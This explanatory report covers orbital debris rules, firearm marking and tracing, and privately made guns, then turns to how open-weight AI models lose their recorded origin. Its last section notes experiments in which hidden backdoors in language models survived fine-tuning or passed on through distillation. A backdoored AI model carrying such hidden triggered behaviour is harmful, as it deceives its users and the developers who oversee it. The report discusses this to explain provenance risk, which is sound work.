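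The rules on sharing orbital data have changed more. The 2020 rule only made applicants disclose whether they planned to share it. The 2026 rules require operators to send accurate and timely predictions of where their satellites will be, including planned manoeuvres, to the US military unit that maintains the catalogue and to at least one other American tracking system approved by the FCC. The agency encourages, but does not yet require, an update every eight hours for satellites in or passing through low orbit and every 24 hours for those above it. These reports will help trackers identify working satellites and predict their manoeuvres, but they will stop when a satellite fails.

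### Limits on risk from unseen debris

Trackability rules keep new satellites above the detectability threshold but do not address debris already below it, so regulators also limit the risk that operators may accept from debris too small to track.

The clearest example is ESA's limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting anything larger than 1 cm after a mission ends. ESA's missions must also re-enter within five years. With the illustrative flux, a satellite of 10 square metres would take ten years to reach the collision limit, so the five-year limit is stricter. In a crowded orbit with ten times that flux, the satellite would reach the collision limit in one year, so its designer would have to bring it down within that year or make it smaller.

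American limits on collision risk depend on the size of the debris. The chance of hitting anything larger than 10 cm must be no more than 1 in 1,000 over the satellite's time in orbit, and the FCC lets operators count this risk as zero while the satellite can steer clear. That assumption is reasonable only because trackers can warn of most objects of that size in low orbit. For smaller debris, the limit is a 1 in 100 chance of a strike that would make the satellite uncontrollable and unable to leave orbit. This second limit is in effect a design rule, since an operator can meet it by adding shielding, moving a vital component or choosing an orbit with less debris.

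Both limits apply to each satellite separately, however many the operator launches. If 5,000 satellites each just met the 1 in 100 limit, the operator could expect to lose control of 50. NASA asked the FCC for extra criteria for large constellations, including that satellites use their engines to descend and remain able to avoid collisions until they are very low. The FCC declined for the time being, partly because neither agency had defined a large constellation.

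All of these calculations depend on the population models. If the flux of millimetre-sized debris at 800 km is several times what ORDEM estimates, an applicant's calculations can show that it meets the limit when its satellites will actually exceed it, and the regulator is unlikely to find out until satellites start to fail.

### Preventing new debris

Regulators can control the sources of small debris more easily than the debris itself. An intact satellite or rocket stage is large enough to track and has a known owner, but if it breaks up, it produces thousands of fragments that are too small to track and have no known owner. Rules on disposal and stored energy therefore apply to intact satellites and rocket stages, to limit the number of these fragments.

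Stored energy matters because most fragments come from explosions and other break-ups, not collisions. ESA counts an average of 9.8 accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades, but only 1.5 a year whose fragments stay in orbit for long. The explosion of a typical rocket stage produces about 240 fragments larger than 10 cm, and 9,500 larger than 1 cm, according to NASA's break-up model. To prevent such explosions, the FCC requires operators to vent leftover fuel, discharge batteries and release pressure at the end of a mission. Compliance is hard to check from the ground because, as ESA points out, venting fuel can look the same as an ordinary orbit adjustment.

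Disposal is much easier to observe, because trackers can see whether a satellite has come down. For decades the usual time limit for disposal was 25 years after the end of the mission. ESA reduced it to five for its own missions in 2023, and the FCC's current limit for low orbit is also five. Amazon and Telesat, which operate or plan satellite networks, objected that nobody could guarantee a future re-entry, so applicants under the FCC's 2026 rules certify only that they will design and operate their satellites to meet the deadline. The five years start when a satellite can no longer avoid collisions, or, if it never could, when it finishes its main task. An operator can therefore delay the deadline by keeping a retired satellite manoeuvrable.

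Compliance is high across all satellites but much lower among those heavier than a tonne, which would produce the most fragments. Of the satellites lighter than a tonne that have finished their missions in low orbit since 2020, between 86% and 99%, depending on size, were in orbits from which drag alone would remove them within 25 years. Many of them belonged to large constellations that fly low. ESA found that only 57% of the heavier satellites were on course to leave within 25 years.

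The harder test is what happens to objects that will not come down in time unless someone moves them. The ranges below cover yearly results over roughly the last decade:

| Objects in low orbit that had to be moved | Met the 25-year limit | Met the 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 5–85% | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages | 45–90% | 30–80% |

Compliance is improving, and the share of rocket stages that operators steer into a controlled re-entry has risen from 10% to over 65% in a decade. But ESA concludes that compliance is still too low to keep the orbital environment sustainable. The common target is for 90% of disposals to succeed, and the FCC asks for the same probability of success for each satellite. At that rate, 500 out of 5,000 satellites would stay in orbit. ESA argues that the rate will have to come close to 100%, and that even then disposal would not remove the objects already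 there. In its simulations, debris in low orbit keeps multiplying through collisions even if all launches stop.

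## How firearms are marked and traced

Regulators who deal with debris concentrate on intact satellites because a fragment carries nothing to link it to an owner. If the manufacturer marks a firearm, it can carry such a link for as long as it exists. To find the owner, an investigator has to look up the mark in records that other people keep, so a trace also needs a record of each transfer and an authority or company that will answer the investigator's request.

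Each record identifies only the next holder. If a wholesaler has lost the page showing which shop bought a pistol, the shop may still have the buyer's name on file, but the investigator doesn't know which shop to call. Small chances of failure at each step therefore add up. Suppose a trace depends on one legible mark and three records, and each of the four has a 95% chance of being usable. If the failures are independent, the trace succeeds 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With an 85% chance at each step, it succeeds only 52% of the time.

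### What the International Tracing Instrument asks for

The UN's International Tracing Instrument defines tracing as following an illicit weapon from its manufacturer or importer, through the lines of supply, to the point where it became illicit. A trace can therefore succeed without identifying the person who was holding the gun.

The maker's mark should give the manufacturer's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. Different makers use the same serial numbers, so the number alone isn't enough. States with another system may keep it if it combines simple geometric symbols with a code and lets any other state recognise the country of manufacture. Kalashnikov rifles from the Soviet factory at Izhevsk, for example, carry an arrow inside a triangle. The unique mark belongs on the frame or receiver because an owner can replace a barrel or slide in minutes, and a number stamped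 only on that part would be lost with it.

The Instrument is weaker on import marks, which it calls for only to the extent possible. Small Arms Survey called the failure to make them mandatory a key weakness. An import mark lets an investigator go straight to the last country known to have legally imported the gun. Without one, the investigator has to start from the gun's manufacture, perhaps decades earlier, and follow every export since.

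Marks should also be durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable after someone has tried to remove them. The marking method affects recovery. A forensic scientist who advises Conflict Armament Research, a group that investigates where weapons in war zones come from, told a United Nations panel in June 2026 that a steel stamp compresses the metal underneath the number as well as denting the surface. Criminals usually file or grind away only the visible dent. When examiners then apply acid, the compressed metal reacts differently from the metal around it, and the number reappears.

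An old rule of thumb is that the compression under a stamped mark reaches six times as deep as the mark. Brazil requires marks at least 0.1 mm deep, so by that rule a criminal would have to remove about 0.6 mm of steel to be sure of destroying the number. The rule does not hold for the aluminium and zinc alloys in many modern guns, or for laser engraving, which leaves no compressed layer. Manufacturers increasingly prefer laser engraving because it is faster and cheaper, but many laboratories no longer try to recover laser-engraved numbers. One scientist proposed, as a compromise, that makers stamp the serial number and engrave everything else, since examiners can usually work out the maker and model from a gun's appearance.

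Under the Instrument, states should keep records for the minimum periods of 30 and 20 years and collect the files of companies that go out of business. Each state names a contact point for trace requests. A state requesting a trace should describe the weapon and its marks, explain how it was found and why it appears to be illicit, and state how it will use the information. The state that receives the request should acknowledge it within a reasonable time and supply the information it has.

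Negotiators agreed to make the Instrument politically rather than legally binding only on the evening of 17 June 2005, when their mandate was about to expire. According to Small Arms Survey, the United States opposed a treaty throughout, while the European Union, Latin America and the Caribbean, and sub-Saharan Africa all wanted one. Opponents argued that a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and only after a long delay, whereas a political text would apply at once to every UN member, including every country that makes small arms. The UN's Firearms Protocol, a 2001 treaty, does bind only the states that joined it. Opponents also argued that a political text could work as well as a legal one if its commitments were precise and governments had the will to carry them out. That argument now looks weaker, because the number of states submitting national reports on small arms fell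 from 120 in 2018 to 83 in 2026, according to figures the UN Secretariat presented in June (United Nations, 2026).

Negotiators also left out ammunition, which some states considered outside their mandate. A gunman often takes the gun and leaves the cartridge cases, so the Instrument does not cover what police are most likely to find at such a scene. Police can still compare the scratches and dents on the cases. Brazil has linked 40 laboratories in a national system for comparing them, which produces about ten leads a day, three of which connect a seized gun to an earlier crime. A match can show that one gun was fired at two scenes, but not who bought it.

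### Following a pistol through American records

Suppose police in Ohio find a 9 mm Glock pistol, the most common type of gun in American traces, under a car seat. They send its make, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center, which may trace a gun only for a criminal investigation. Congress has barred ATF from building a national register of gun owners, so the staff start with the company that made or imported the pistol and ask which wholesaler bought it. The wholesaler names the shop it sold the pistol to, and the shop finds the form the buyer filled in. ATF then gives the buyer's name to the police.

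If the shop has closed, ATF should have its records, because dealers must send them in within 30 days of going out of business. According to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, staff used such records to complete 46% of the requests received in 2022 and 2023. Without that archive, far more American traces would fail, even if every serial number were perfect.

The trace usually stops at the first retail buyer. Federal law doesn't require private owners to record sales or gifts of guns, and thieves don't keep records. If the buyer later sold the pistol to a pawnshop, the pawnbroker would have to record the next customer, but the earlier records wouldn't lead ATF to that pawnshop.

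Most traced guns had changed hands in some such way. In 56% of the successful traces of 2022 and 2023, the person found with the gun was not the buyer, and in 13% that person was the buyer. In the remaining 31%, police had no known possessor. Among the traces where both people were known, they were different in 81%.

The buyer's name is still useful because detectives can ask the buyer what happened to the gun, and analysts can look for buyers or shops that turn up repeatedly in traces. ATF treats a gap of less than three years between sale and recovery as a possible sign of trafficking, and 49% of the guns traced in 2023 had a gap that short.

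| Year | Trace requests | Traced to a buyer | Share | Not traced to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 337,903 | 252,345 | 74.7% | 85,558 |
| 2019 | 365,937 | 278,313 | 76.1% | 87,624 |
| 2021 | 460,024 | 365,501 | 79.5% | 94,523 |
| 2023 | 515,121 | 411,207 | 79.8% | 103,914 |

The share of successful traces rose by five percentage points, but police submitted so many more guns that the number without an identified buyer also rose, by about a fifth. Some of the improvement may come from the guns being newer, since recent sales are easier to look up. The median time between sale and recovery halved from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 in 2021. However, it rose to 2.9 years in 2023 without the success rate falling, so newer guns can't be the whole explanation.

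The table covers only guns that police recovered in the United States and chose to submit, so it doesn't show what share of all recovered guns ATF could trace.

### Traces that cross a border

Tracing a gun within the United States mostly involves companies that are accountable to one federal agency. Once a gun has crossed a border, investigators depend on foreign companies and governments that are not accountable to them.

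A Brazilian federal police expert described one such trace to the UN panel. Examiners in several laboratories were restoring serial numbers on guns from one Croatian manufacturer. Each case looked isolated until the police pooled their results and saw the same make in several Brazilian states. Through the manufacturer, investigators identified an importer in Paraguay. The Paraguayan authorities then helped them identify the traffickers in Brazil and their suppliers.

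The expert presented the case as an argument for forensic laboratories, shared data, dedicated investigators and international cooperation, but said difficulties remain. Brazilian police seize more than 100,000 firearms a year, and many have never appeared in the national database, which dates only from a 2003 law. Before then, each state kept its own register, so tracing a gun that had moved between Brazilian states could also be difficult.

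The UN Secretariat's analysis of national reports put the match rate for international trace requests at 42% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, with rates as low as 6% in some categories. The official who presented the figures did not define a match, so the comparison with ATF's 80% is loose, but the gap is large.

Only 22 countries reported tracing data. In the previous round, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 21 among 100 reporting states. The number of tracing requests that states reported issuing rose by 400% between 2022 and 2025, while the number they reported receiving rose by only 200%. Every request that one state issues should reach another, so the two numbers would rise together if reporting were complete. States are evidently leaving many requests out of their reports.

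### Why marked guns go untraced

Some traces fail at the start because an officer misreads the mark. Guns carry model numbers, patent numbers, proof marks and importers' stamps as well as serial numbers, and an officer unfamiliar with the make can easily copy down the wrong one. An officer who confuses two factories' symbols will send the request to the wrong country. At the 2026 meeting, states recommended attaching high-resolution photographs of the marks to every request and using Interpol's reference table of firearms to check the make and model. Guns assembled from interchangeable parts can also cause errors because one weapon can carry two different serial numbers.

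Guns also outlast their records. If a rifle was made and exported in 1990, a state that kept only to the Instrument's minimum could have discarded the export record in 2010 and the manufacturing record in 2020. Paper files burn, get lost in wars or sit in warehouses where nobody can search them. A researcher from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, told the panel that digital record-keeping was the one technology that seemed useful everywhere. Newer marks such as QR codes depend on it, because a code is of little use without a database that links it to a gun.

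Finally, a state might not reply to a request. The Instrument lets it delay, restrict or refuse an answer to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or its national security, and campaigners criticised the national security exception from the start. Many states probably fail to reply for more mundane reasons. Of the 193 UN members, the Secretariat counted 69 with tracing procedures and 54 that cooperate with Interpol on tracing. A state without procedures may have no official assigned to search the records, and the Instrument provides no penalty for ignoring a request.

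### What states agreed in 2026

States review the Instrument every two years, together with the Programme of Action, a broader political agreement on small arms from 2001. About 140 states met for the review in New York from 1 to 5 June 2026. At the opening, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, urged them to require tamper-resistant marks and real-time digital records for every newly made weapon, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2026).

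States adopted an outcome document by 128 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the closing session. In it, they resolve to take measures against illicit manufacture, trade and diversion. A late amendment made these measures subject to each state's constitutional and legal system, "without prejudice" to its commitments under international law. The "without prejudice" phrase arguably does little to protect the Instrument, which is not legally binding. A government that doesn't want to change its rules on marking or records can cite its domestic law.

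The United States had asked for separate votes on three paragraphs and Iran on two, but the meeting refused by 94 votes to 3, with 24 abstentions. An observer wrote in Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026) that the two countries' concerns were not directly related to the arms trade. That is fair for the dispute over the word "gender", but some of the other objections affect tracing. The United States rejected any suggestion that the agreements commit states to transferring technology, and wanted countries to manage without continuing help from donors. States ask for the most assistance with marking, record-keeping and tracing. Iran wanted the text to reaffirm that the measures were voluntary.

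States left the technical questions to a new expert group, which met for the first time on 4 and 5 June. States did not adopt the summary that its chair, Michael Imran Kanu of Sierra Leone, wrote on his own responsibility. The summary covers a suggestion to stamp the serial number and use lasers for the other marks, and a proposal that manufacturers designate one main component and national databases record only that component's number. Experts disagreed about how useful marks on other parts are, and reported that practices differ on how deep a mark must be for laboratories to recover it.

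The group meets again in 2028 and has until 2030 to agree on recommendations by consensus, so any single state can block them. Consensus on small arms has already become harder to reach. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 178 to 1 for its annual resolution on the illicit trade, which it had adopted without a vote from 2022 to 2025. Only the United States voted against it, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択* (2026).

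## Firearms without usable marks

Tracing a gun starts with its mark, and police are finding more guns without a usable one. Some were never marked. On others, a criminal removed the number, or the maker put it on plastic that doesn't hold it. Some guns have so many interchangeable parts that officers can't tell which number, if any, identifies the weapon.

### How a gun escapes tracing

A *privately made firearm*, or ghost gun, is one that someone other than a licensed manufacturer made or assembled, usually without a serial number. Some people buy a kit with an unfinished frame, and others use a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine. *Technological Developments in Small Arms*, a primer by Nicolin, Domit and colleagues for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes almost entirely printed guns from hybrids that combine printed parts with ordinary metal ones. The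 hybrids last longer, and instructions now online have made them much easier to build.

In November 2021, officers searching a basement in Wisconsin found several 3D printers and a working .22 pistol made of printed plastic. The pistol did not set off an airport-grade metal detector when ATF tested it. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis* calls this the first documented police seizure of a working printed gun that metal detectors could not find. The pistol also had no serial number, but investigators could easily tell who was responsible because they already had a suspect and found the gun beside his printers.

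Police may still be able to trace a gun after a criminal removes its serial number, if a laboratory restores the number or the same number survives on another part.

Many pistols now have polymer frames, which are lighter and cheaper than metal ones but make marking harder even when everybody follows the rules. A number marked directly on polymer is easier to erase than one on metal, and few laboratories can recover it once erased. Nearly all manufacturers therefore put the number on metal, either on a small plate set into the frame or on an internal part that shows through a window in the plastic. Removing the plate should ruin the frame, but Nicolin and colleagues report that people have removed plates from some models without doing critical damage. A number seen through a window is easier to restore if someone erases it, but officers may not realise that it is the gun's main number.

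IANSA's *Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls*, a factsheet from a network of groups that campaign against gun violence, gives a more hopeful view of marking plastic directly, by laser or by pressing in a pattern of dots. One reason to doubt this is that the manufacturers themselves have moved away from marking plastic, and IANSA warns that laser marks are easy to erase.

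A *modular* weapon has a core component to which the owner can attach different barrels, stocks and other parts, sometimes changing the calibre. On AR-15-pattern rifles, even the receiver comes in two halves, and many companies sell compatible parts. An officer may therefore find several serial numbers on one rifle when the national database holds only one of them. Countries and manufacturers can also disagree about which part should carry the main number.

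According to IANSA, some forensic experts argue that several numbers on one weapon give investigators more clues, but the numbers help only if somebody recorded them and can search for them. Even ordinary guns cause confusion. Experts interviewed by Nicolin and colleagues estimate that 20–40% of international trace requests identify the weapon wrongly or incompletely.

When the law concentrates on one part of a gun, making that part illegally can leave the whole gun unmarked. A SIG Sauer P250 pistol recovered at the scene of a homicide had no number on any part. The P250 is a modular design built around a metal firing unit that fits inside the grip. Someone had made the firing unit illegally and combined it with factory parts that were unregulated and unmarked.

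### Counting unmarked guns

American police recovered 92,702 suspected privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023 and submitted them to ATF, with 54,722 (59%) recovered in 2022 and 2023. ATF counts the submissions as traces, but most of these guns have no serial number to follow, so the trace only records where and when police found them.

| Year | Suspected privately made firearms | Of which conversion devices | Share of all guns traced |
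|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | – | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 5.3% |

Over the seven years, these guns made up 3.1% of the 2,959,257 that police recovered in the United States and had traced. Published shares differ partly because writers choose different periods and divide by different totals. The share for 2022 and 2023 alone is 5.3%. It falls to 4.3% when measured against all 1,276,796 trace requests ATF received in those two years, which include requests from abroad and for guns recovered earlier.

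The count also depends on how privately made firearms are defined. *Conversion devices* are small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. Federal law treats each one as a machine gun, so ATF counts home-made ones as privately made firearms, although they can't fire anything by themselves. Without them, the total fell 11%, from 24,308 in 2022 to 21,674 in 2023. They can also distort local figures. North Dakota submitted 17 privately made firearms in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two. It also accounts for 980 conversion devices, so these probably explain nearly all of the increase, and they may have come from one or two large seizures.

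ATF attributes the national rise both to an increase in the number of privately made firearms and to police getting better at recognising and reporting them. Its data can't fully separate the two. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* warns that traced guns are not a random sample, and ATF thinks police have recovered many more privately made firearms than they have submitted for tracing.

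A general habit of submitting more guns for tracing explains little of the rise in privately made firearms. The average number of guns traced each year was 35% higher in 2022–23 than in 2017–21, while the number of privately made ones was 3.6 times as high. Homicides are a better test, because detectives have a strong reason to trace a murder weapon whatever their department's usual practice. Adding up ATF's crime codes gives 734 privately made firearms linked to homicides or attempted homicides in 2017–21 and 958 in 2022–23. That is a 3.3-fold rise in the yearly average, almost as much as the overall increase. Detectives may also have become better at recognising these guns, but a large part of the increase was probably real.

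The geographic pattern is harder to interpret. ATF reports that yearly recoveries rose by 102% in California and by 391% everywhere else, but its average for California divides a five-year total by four. The correct increase for California is 153%. The larger increase elsewhere might mean that police in other states learned to look for these guns later, but it also fits a market that started in California and spread.

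Privately made firearms can account for the whole increase in guns that ATF failed to trace to a buyer. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of untraced guns rose by about 18,400, while the number of privately made firearms submitted for tracing rose by about 25,900. If ATF traced none of these to a buyer, its success rate for all other guns rose from 75% to 84%. Tracing has therefore improved for guns that have marks but hardly works for a growing group without usable ones, a difference that the overall rate of about 80% doesn't show.

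Later figures will be hard to compare with these because ATF changed its tracing software in August 2024 to make printed guns and conversion devices easier to report. Some of any increase after that date will come from this change.

### The federal rule on kits and unfinished parts

American law regulates a gun mainly through its frame or receiver, which a licensed manufacturer has to mark. For years companies sold kits and nearly finished frames without serial numbers or background checks, reasoning that an unfinished frame was not yet a firearm. ATF's rule of August 2022 extended the definition to kits and parts that a buyer can "readily" turn into a working gun. It required sellers to get a licence, mark these products, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds.

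ATF weighs eight factors, including time, skill, equipment and expense, to decide whether something can "readily" become a gun. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2. It decided only that the Gun Control Act, the main federal gun law, lets ATF regulate some easily completed kits and unfinished frames. It did not consider whether the rule violates the Constitution.

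AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026), which relied on anonymous sources, reports that in 2026 the Justice Department first asked a court for time to revise the rule, then signalled that it would leave it alone, and then told the plaintiffs that a new version was coming. By May, ATF had committed only to finishing its legal review and putting any proposed change out for public comment, according to its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*.

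In August a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, held key parts of the rule unconstitutional. His order stops ATF from enforcing them against the company Defense Distributed and against current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026). The rule still applies to the rest of the industry, and NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called the decision a "narrow but important win".

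The Second Amendment Foundation argues that ATF has regulated items that are not guns. Its *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026) calls the unfinished parts "non-functional" and "critically, non-firearm". Schmitt (2026), a Republican senator who helped bring a lawsuit against the rule when he was Missouri's attorney general, told ATF that the rule "severely burdened" a hobby with roots in colonial America, and that its unclear standards gave gun owners too little notice of what was illegal.

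O'Connor accepted both arguments. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but he found that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, while the ATF rule is meant to help police trace guns and to keep guns from people barred from owning them. He also held that the eight factors don't tell anyone when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm.

The stronger complaint about ATF's rule is that it is vague. Most satellite operators can tell from the FCC's ten-centimetre presumption whether they comply, but the ATF rule has no comparable safe figure, and someone who guesses wrong may face prosecution. ATF could set a number of minutes or tools, though sellers would then design kits to fall just outside it. The hobbyists' complaint is weaker, because ATF lets people make guns for their own use and generally doesn't require them to add a serial number.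 They do, however, have to buy their kits through licensed sellers who keep records.

The evidence that the rule reduced crime is thin. Recoveries of privately made firearms other than conversion devices fell by 11% in 2023, the first full year after it took effect. The fall is consistent with fewer kits reaching criminals, but several states had also tightened their own laws, and one year is a short period to judge. Kits sold before the rule are also still in circulation. Recoveries of conversion devices doubled in the same year even though unregistered ones were already illegal, so changing a definition may do little to stop people who print the parts themselves.

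### Marking guns when dealers take them in

The 2022 rule also requires licensed dealers to put a serial number on any unmarked gun they take into stock. ATF can then trace the gun from the dealer to the next buyer, although the record won't show who made it. The requirement applies only to guns that somebody brings to a dealer, and criminals have little reason to bring theirs.

When ATF first proposed the rule, *ATF Proposed Rule Would Upend Firearm Industry And Cripple Hobbyists* (2021), in the National Rifle Association's magazine America's 1st Freedom, argued that federal statute gave no basis for either the new marking process or the requirement that dealers keep their records indefinitely. ATF has since proposed limiting this requirement to 20 or 30 years, according to the law firm Wiley's *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden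 Reduction*. Since most traced guns are fairly recent purchases, a 20-year limit would probably cause only a small share of traces to fail.

A criminal case about ordinary gun dealing poses a more serious threat to tracing. In *United States v. Deare*, decided on 19 November 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Second Amendment covers the sale of guns. It sent a challenge to the dealer licensing and record-keeping laws back to the trial court, which must now reconsider whether they are constitutional. The laws have not been struck down, but if they eventually were, ATF could lose the records it uses to trace even marked guns.

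### State laws

ATF counts at least 17 states, plus the District of Columbia, that regulate privately made firearms. Some require serial numbers, and others restrict sales, possession or 3D printing. State law may matter more for these guns than for ordinary ones, because makers often sell them locally. Among ATF trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021 in which agents identified the route, 68% of those involving privately made firearms included trafficking within a single state, compared with 56% overall.

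But it is hard to show that any state law has worked. Since 2018 California has required people who make guns at home to get a serial number from the state. Its police still submitted two and a half times as many privately made firearms per year in 2022–23 as in 2017–21, though the state's share of the national total fell from 55% to 39%. These figures can be used to argue for or against the law, but they don't show how many such guns California would have had without it.

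### Controls on printers and files

TechSpot reported that California's Assembly had passed a bill requiring 3D printers to include software that blocks the printing of gun parts. The software would have to recognise a gun part from its shape, and many ordinary brackets and housings have similar shapes.

Suppose one 3D-print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and print-blocking software catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking 1% of other jobs. In a million jobs, it would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the number of harmless objects blocked to about 100, but the software would probably then miss more gun parts. Older and home-built printers wouldn't have the software.

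New Jersey has instead made it a crime to distribute digital design files for 3D-printing a gun to people without a manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, and the Second Amendment Foundation argued that the law was unconstitutional censorship. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, as AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) reports. In August the two groups asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

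Even if New Jersey wins, it can act only against distributors it can identify and reach. Defense Distributed first got permission to publish its files in a 2018 settlement with the Justice Department, which a federal judge ruled illegal in 2019. A court can order a website to remove a file but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Governments have the same problem with published model weights.

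### The United Nations expert group

The UN's new expert group on small arms has to address polymer, modular and 3D-printed weapons together. For modular weapons, Nicolin and colleagues report several suggestions from experts they interviewed. Makers could put "(1)" before the main serial number and "(2)" before the next, so that an officer knows which number to send. The country where a design originated could set one marking scheme for every company that makes compatible parts, and states could record the numbers on all marked parts. Interpol's tracing system can already handle requests for individual components.

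These suggestions are based on expert opinion rather than trials, and recording every component would add a lot of work for governments that already struggle to record one number per gun. The "(1)" and "(2)" labels look like the best value because they would cost manufacturers little and help even in countries with simple databases.

Marking schemes can't help with printed guns, whose makers don't intend to follow them. Nicolin and colleagues instead want the group to discuss where governments could realistically intervene, whether at the design files, the tools or the commercially available parts. The group decides by consensus, and the United States protects private gunmaking more strongly than most countries, so members seem more likely to agree on training and data sharing than on restricting files.

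### Restoring serial numbers

Laboratories recover serial numbers stamped in steel more easily than laser-engraved ones, so an investigator would learn little about a particular gun from an average success rate. Numbers on the metal plates in polymer frames also seem harder to recover, according to Nicolin and colleagues, though the evidence is anecdotal. IANSA notes that examiners can sometimes recover laser-engraved numbers by polishing the surface and studying it under a microscope.

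A partial serial number can still be useful. If an examiner recovers all but two digits, at most 100 numbers remain possible, and the manufacturer's records may show that only some of them belong to the right model. Detectives can then check whether any of the buyers is connected to the suspect. But if the examiner misreads a faint digit, even accurate records lead to the wrong person.

### Linking shootings through cartridge cases

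When a gun fires, its firing pin and the metal face behind the cartridge press small marks into the case. These marks differ from gun to gun and don't depend on a serial number. Technicians photograph cases from shooting scenes and from test shots with recovered guns, then enter the images in ATF's National Integrated Ballistic Information Network. Software looks for similar images, and trained staff review the candidates. ATF's *National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN) Updates and New Analysis* defines the resulting *lead* as an indication that the same gun likely fired the cases.

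According to ATF's then director, Dettelbach, in *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, police had entered about 6.5 million items and received about 1,060,000 leads by December 2023. That is roughly one lead for every six items. Of the traced pistols for which police also had ballistic evidence in 2019–23, 14% had been involved in at least one shooting.

To confirm a lead, a firearms examiner compares the actual cartridge cases under a microscope, but examiners also make mistakes. In a 2014 experiment run by the US government's Ames Laboratory, 218 examiners compared pairs of cartridge cases. They wrongly matched about 1% of the pairs from different guns and wrongly ruled out a match for about 0.4% of the pairs from the same gun. They called about a third of the different-gun pairs inconclusive, and leaving those out raises the false positive rate to about 1.5%. False matches may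 be more likely in searches of a large database than in this experiment, because the software picks out the most similar cases among very many, and some of those will come from different guns.

Ballistic imaging works as well on a privately made pistol as on any other, and can link it to three shootings in different towns. Detectives can then combine the witnesses, camera footage and phone records from all three. But the database doesn't contain the owner's name. If police later arrest someone carrying the pistol, a test shot can connect it to the shootings, but detectives still have to show who was holding it each time.

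Modular pistols also complicate tracing, because the marks on a cartridge case come mostly from parts in the slide and barrel, while the serial number is usually on the frame. If a pistol combines parts from two guns, the ballistic evidence and the sales records may point to different guns. Laboratories can catch the mismatch if they record the numbers on every part.

In *microstamping*, the manufacturer engraves a tiny code on the firing pin, which stamps it on each cartridge case. Police could then identify a gun from a case without having recovered the gun. This requires the manufacturer to add the code and keep records, so it would not help with guns made at home. Researchers have also studied whether the marks a particular printer leaves on a printed gun could serve as evidence. These marks might link a gun to a printer that police have already seized, but police could not use them to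 find a printer's owner without a register of printers.

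## How open-weight models lose their recorded origin

Unlike home-made guns, most of which never had a serial number, open-weight models often start from a documented parent model, and the record of that link is lost later. Someone downloads a model with a name, a licence and documentation, changes it, and uploads the result without repeating those details. Hugging Face doesn't require them, and the new model runs just as well without them.

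The original developer can do little when a model loses its recorded origin, because nobody can recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than three million downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a month.

### What passes to a derivative

| Operation | What the person making the derivative does | What passes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Uploads the same weights under another name | All the weights and behaviour |
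| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new data | The weights, slightly changed, and most of the behaviour |
| Making an adapter | Trains a small add-on file and leaves the parent unchanged | The parent's weights and most of its behaviour, but only when a user loads both files together |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them | A blend of the parents' weights and behaviour |
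| Quantisation | Stores each weight less precisely | Rounded weights and nearly all the behaviour |
| Pruning | Deletes the weights that seem to matter least | The remaining weights and most of the behaviour |
| Distillation | Trains a new model on another model's outputs | Some of the behaviour but none of the weights |

None of these operations automatically passes on the parent model's licence, documentation or name. Those are stored in separate files and fields on the parent's page, and whoever uploads the derivative has to copy them or enter them again.

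An exact copy is the easiest derivative to recognise, because its checksum matches the original's. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, so this method fails for the other operations. An adapter keeps its link to its parent because it contains only adjustments to the parent's weights and cannot be loaded without identifying that parent. The link can disappear once somebody applies the adjustments and publishes the combined weights as a new model.

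Distillation makes a model's origin hardest to trace, because the new model may share no weights with the old one. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco and the start-up VAIL, counts a model as a descendant if its developer formally distilled it from another, but not if the developer only trained it on text generated by another model. An outsider who has only the finished model would struggle to tell which of these had happened.

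Losing the record matters because flaws can pass to a derivative along with useful abilities. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) survived fine-tuning or passed from one model to another through distillation. Researchers had built these backdoors to last, so ordinary flaws may fade more easily. But if someone finds a backdoor in a popular model, people using an undocumented derivative won't know that the warning applies to them.

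### How quickly use restrictions disappear

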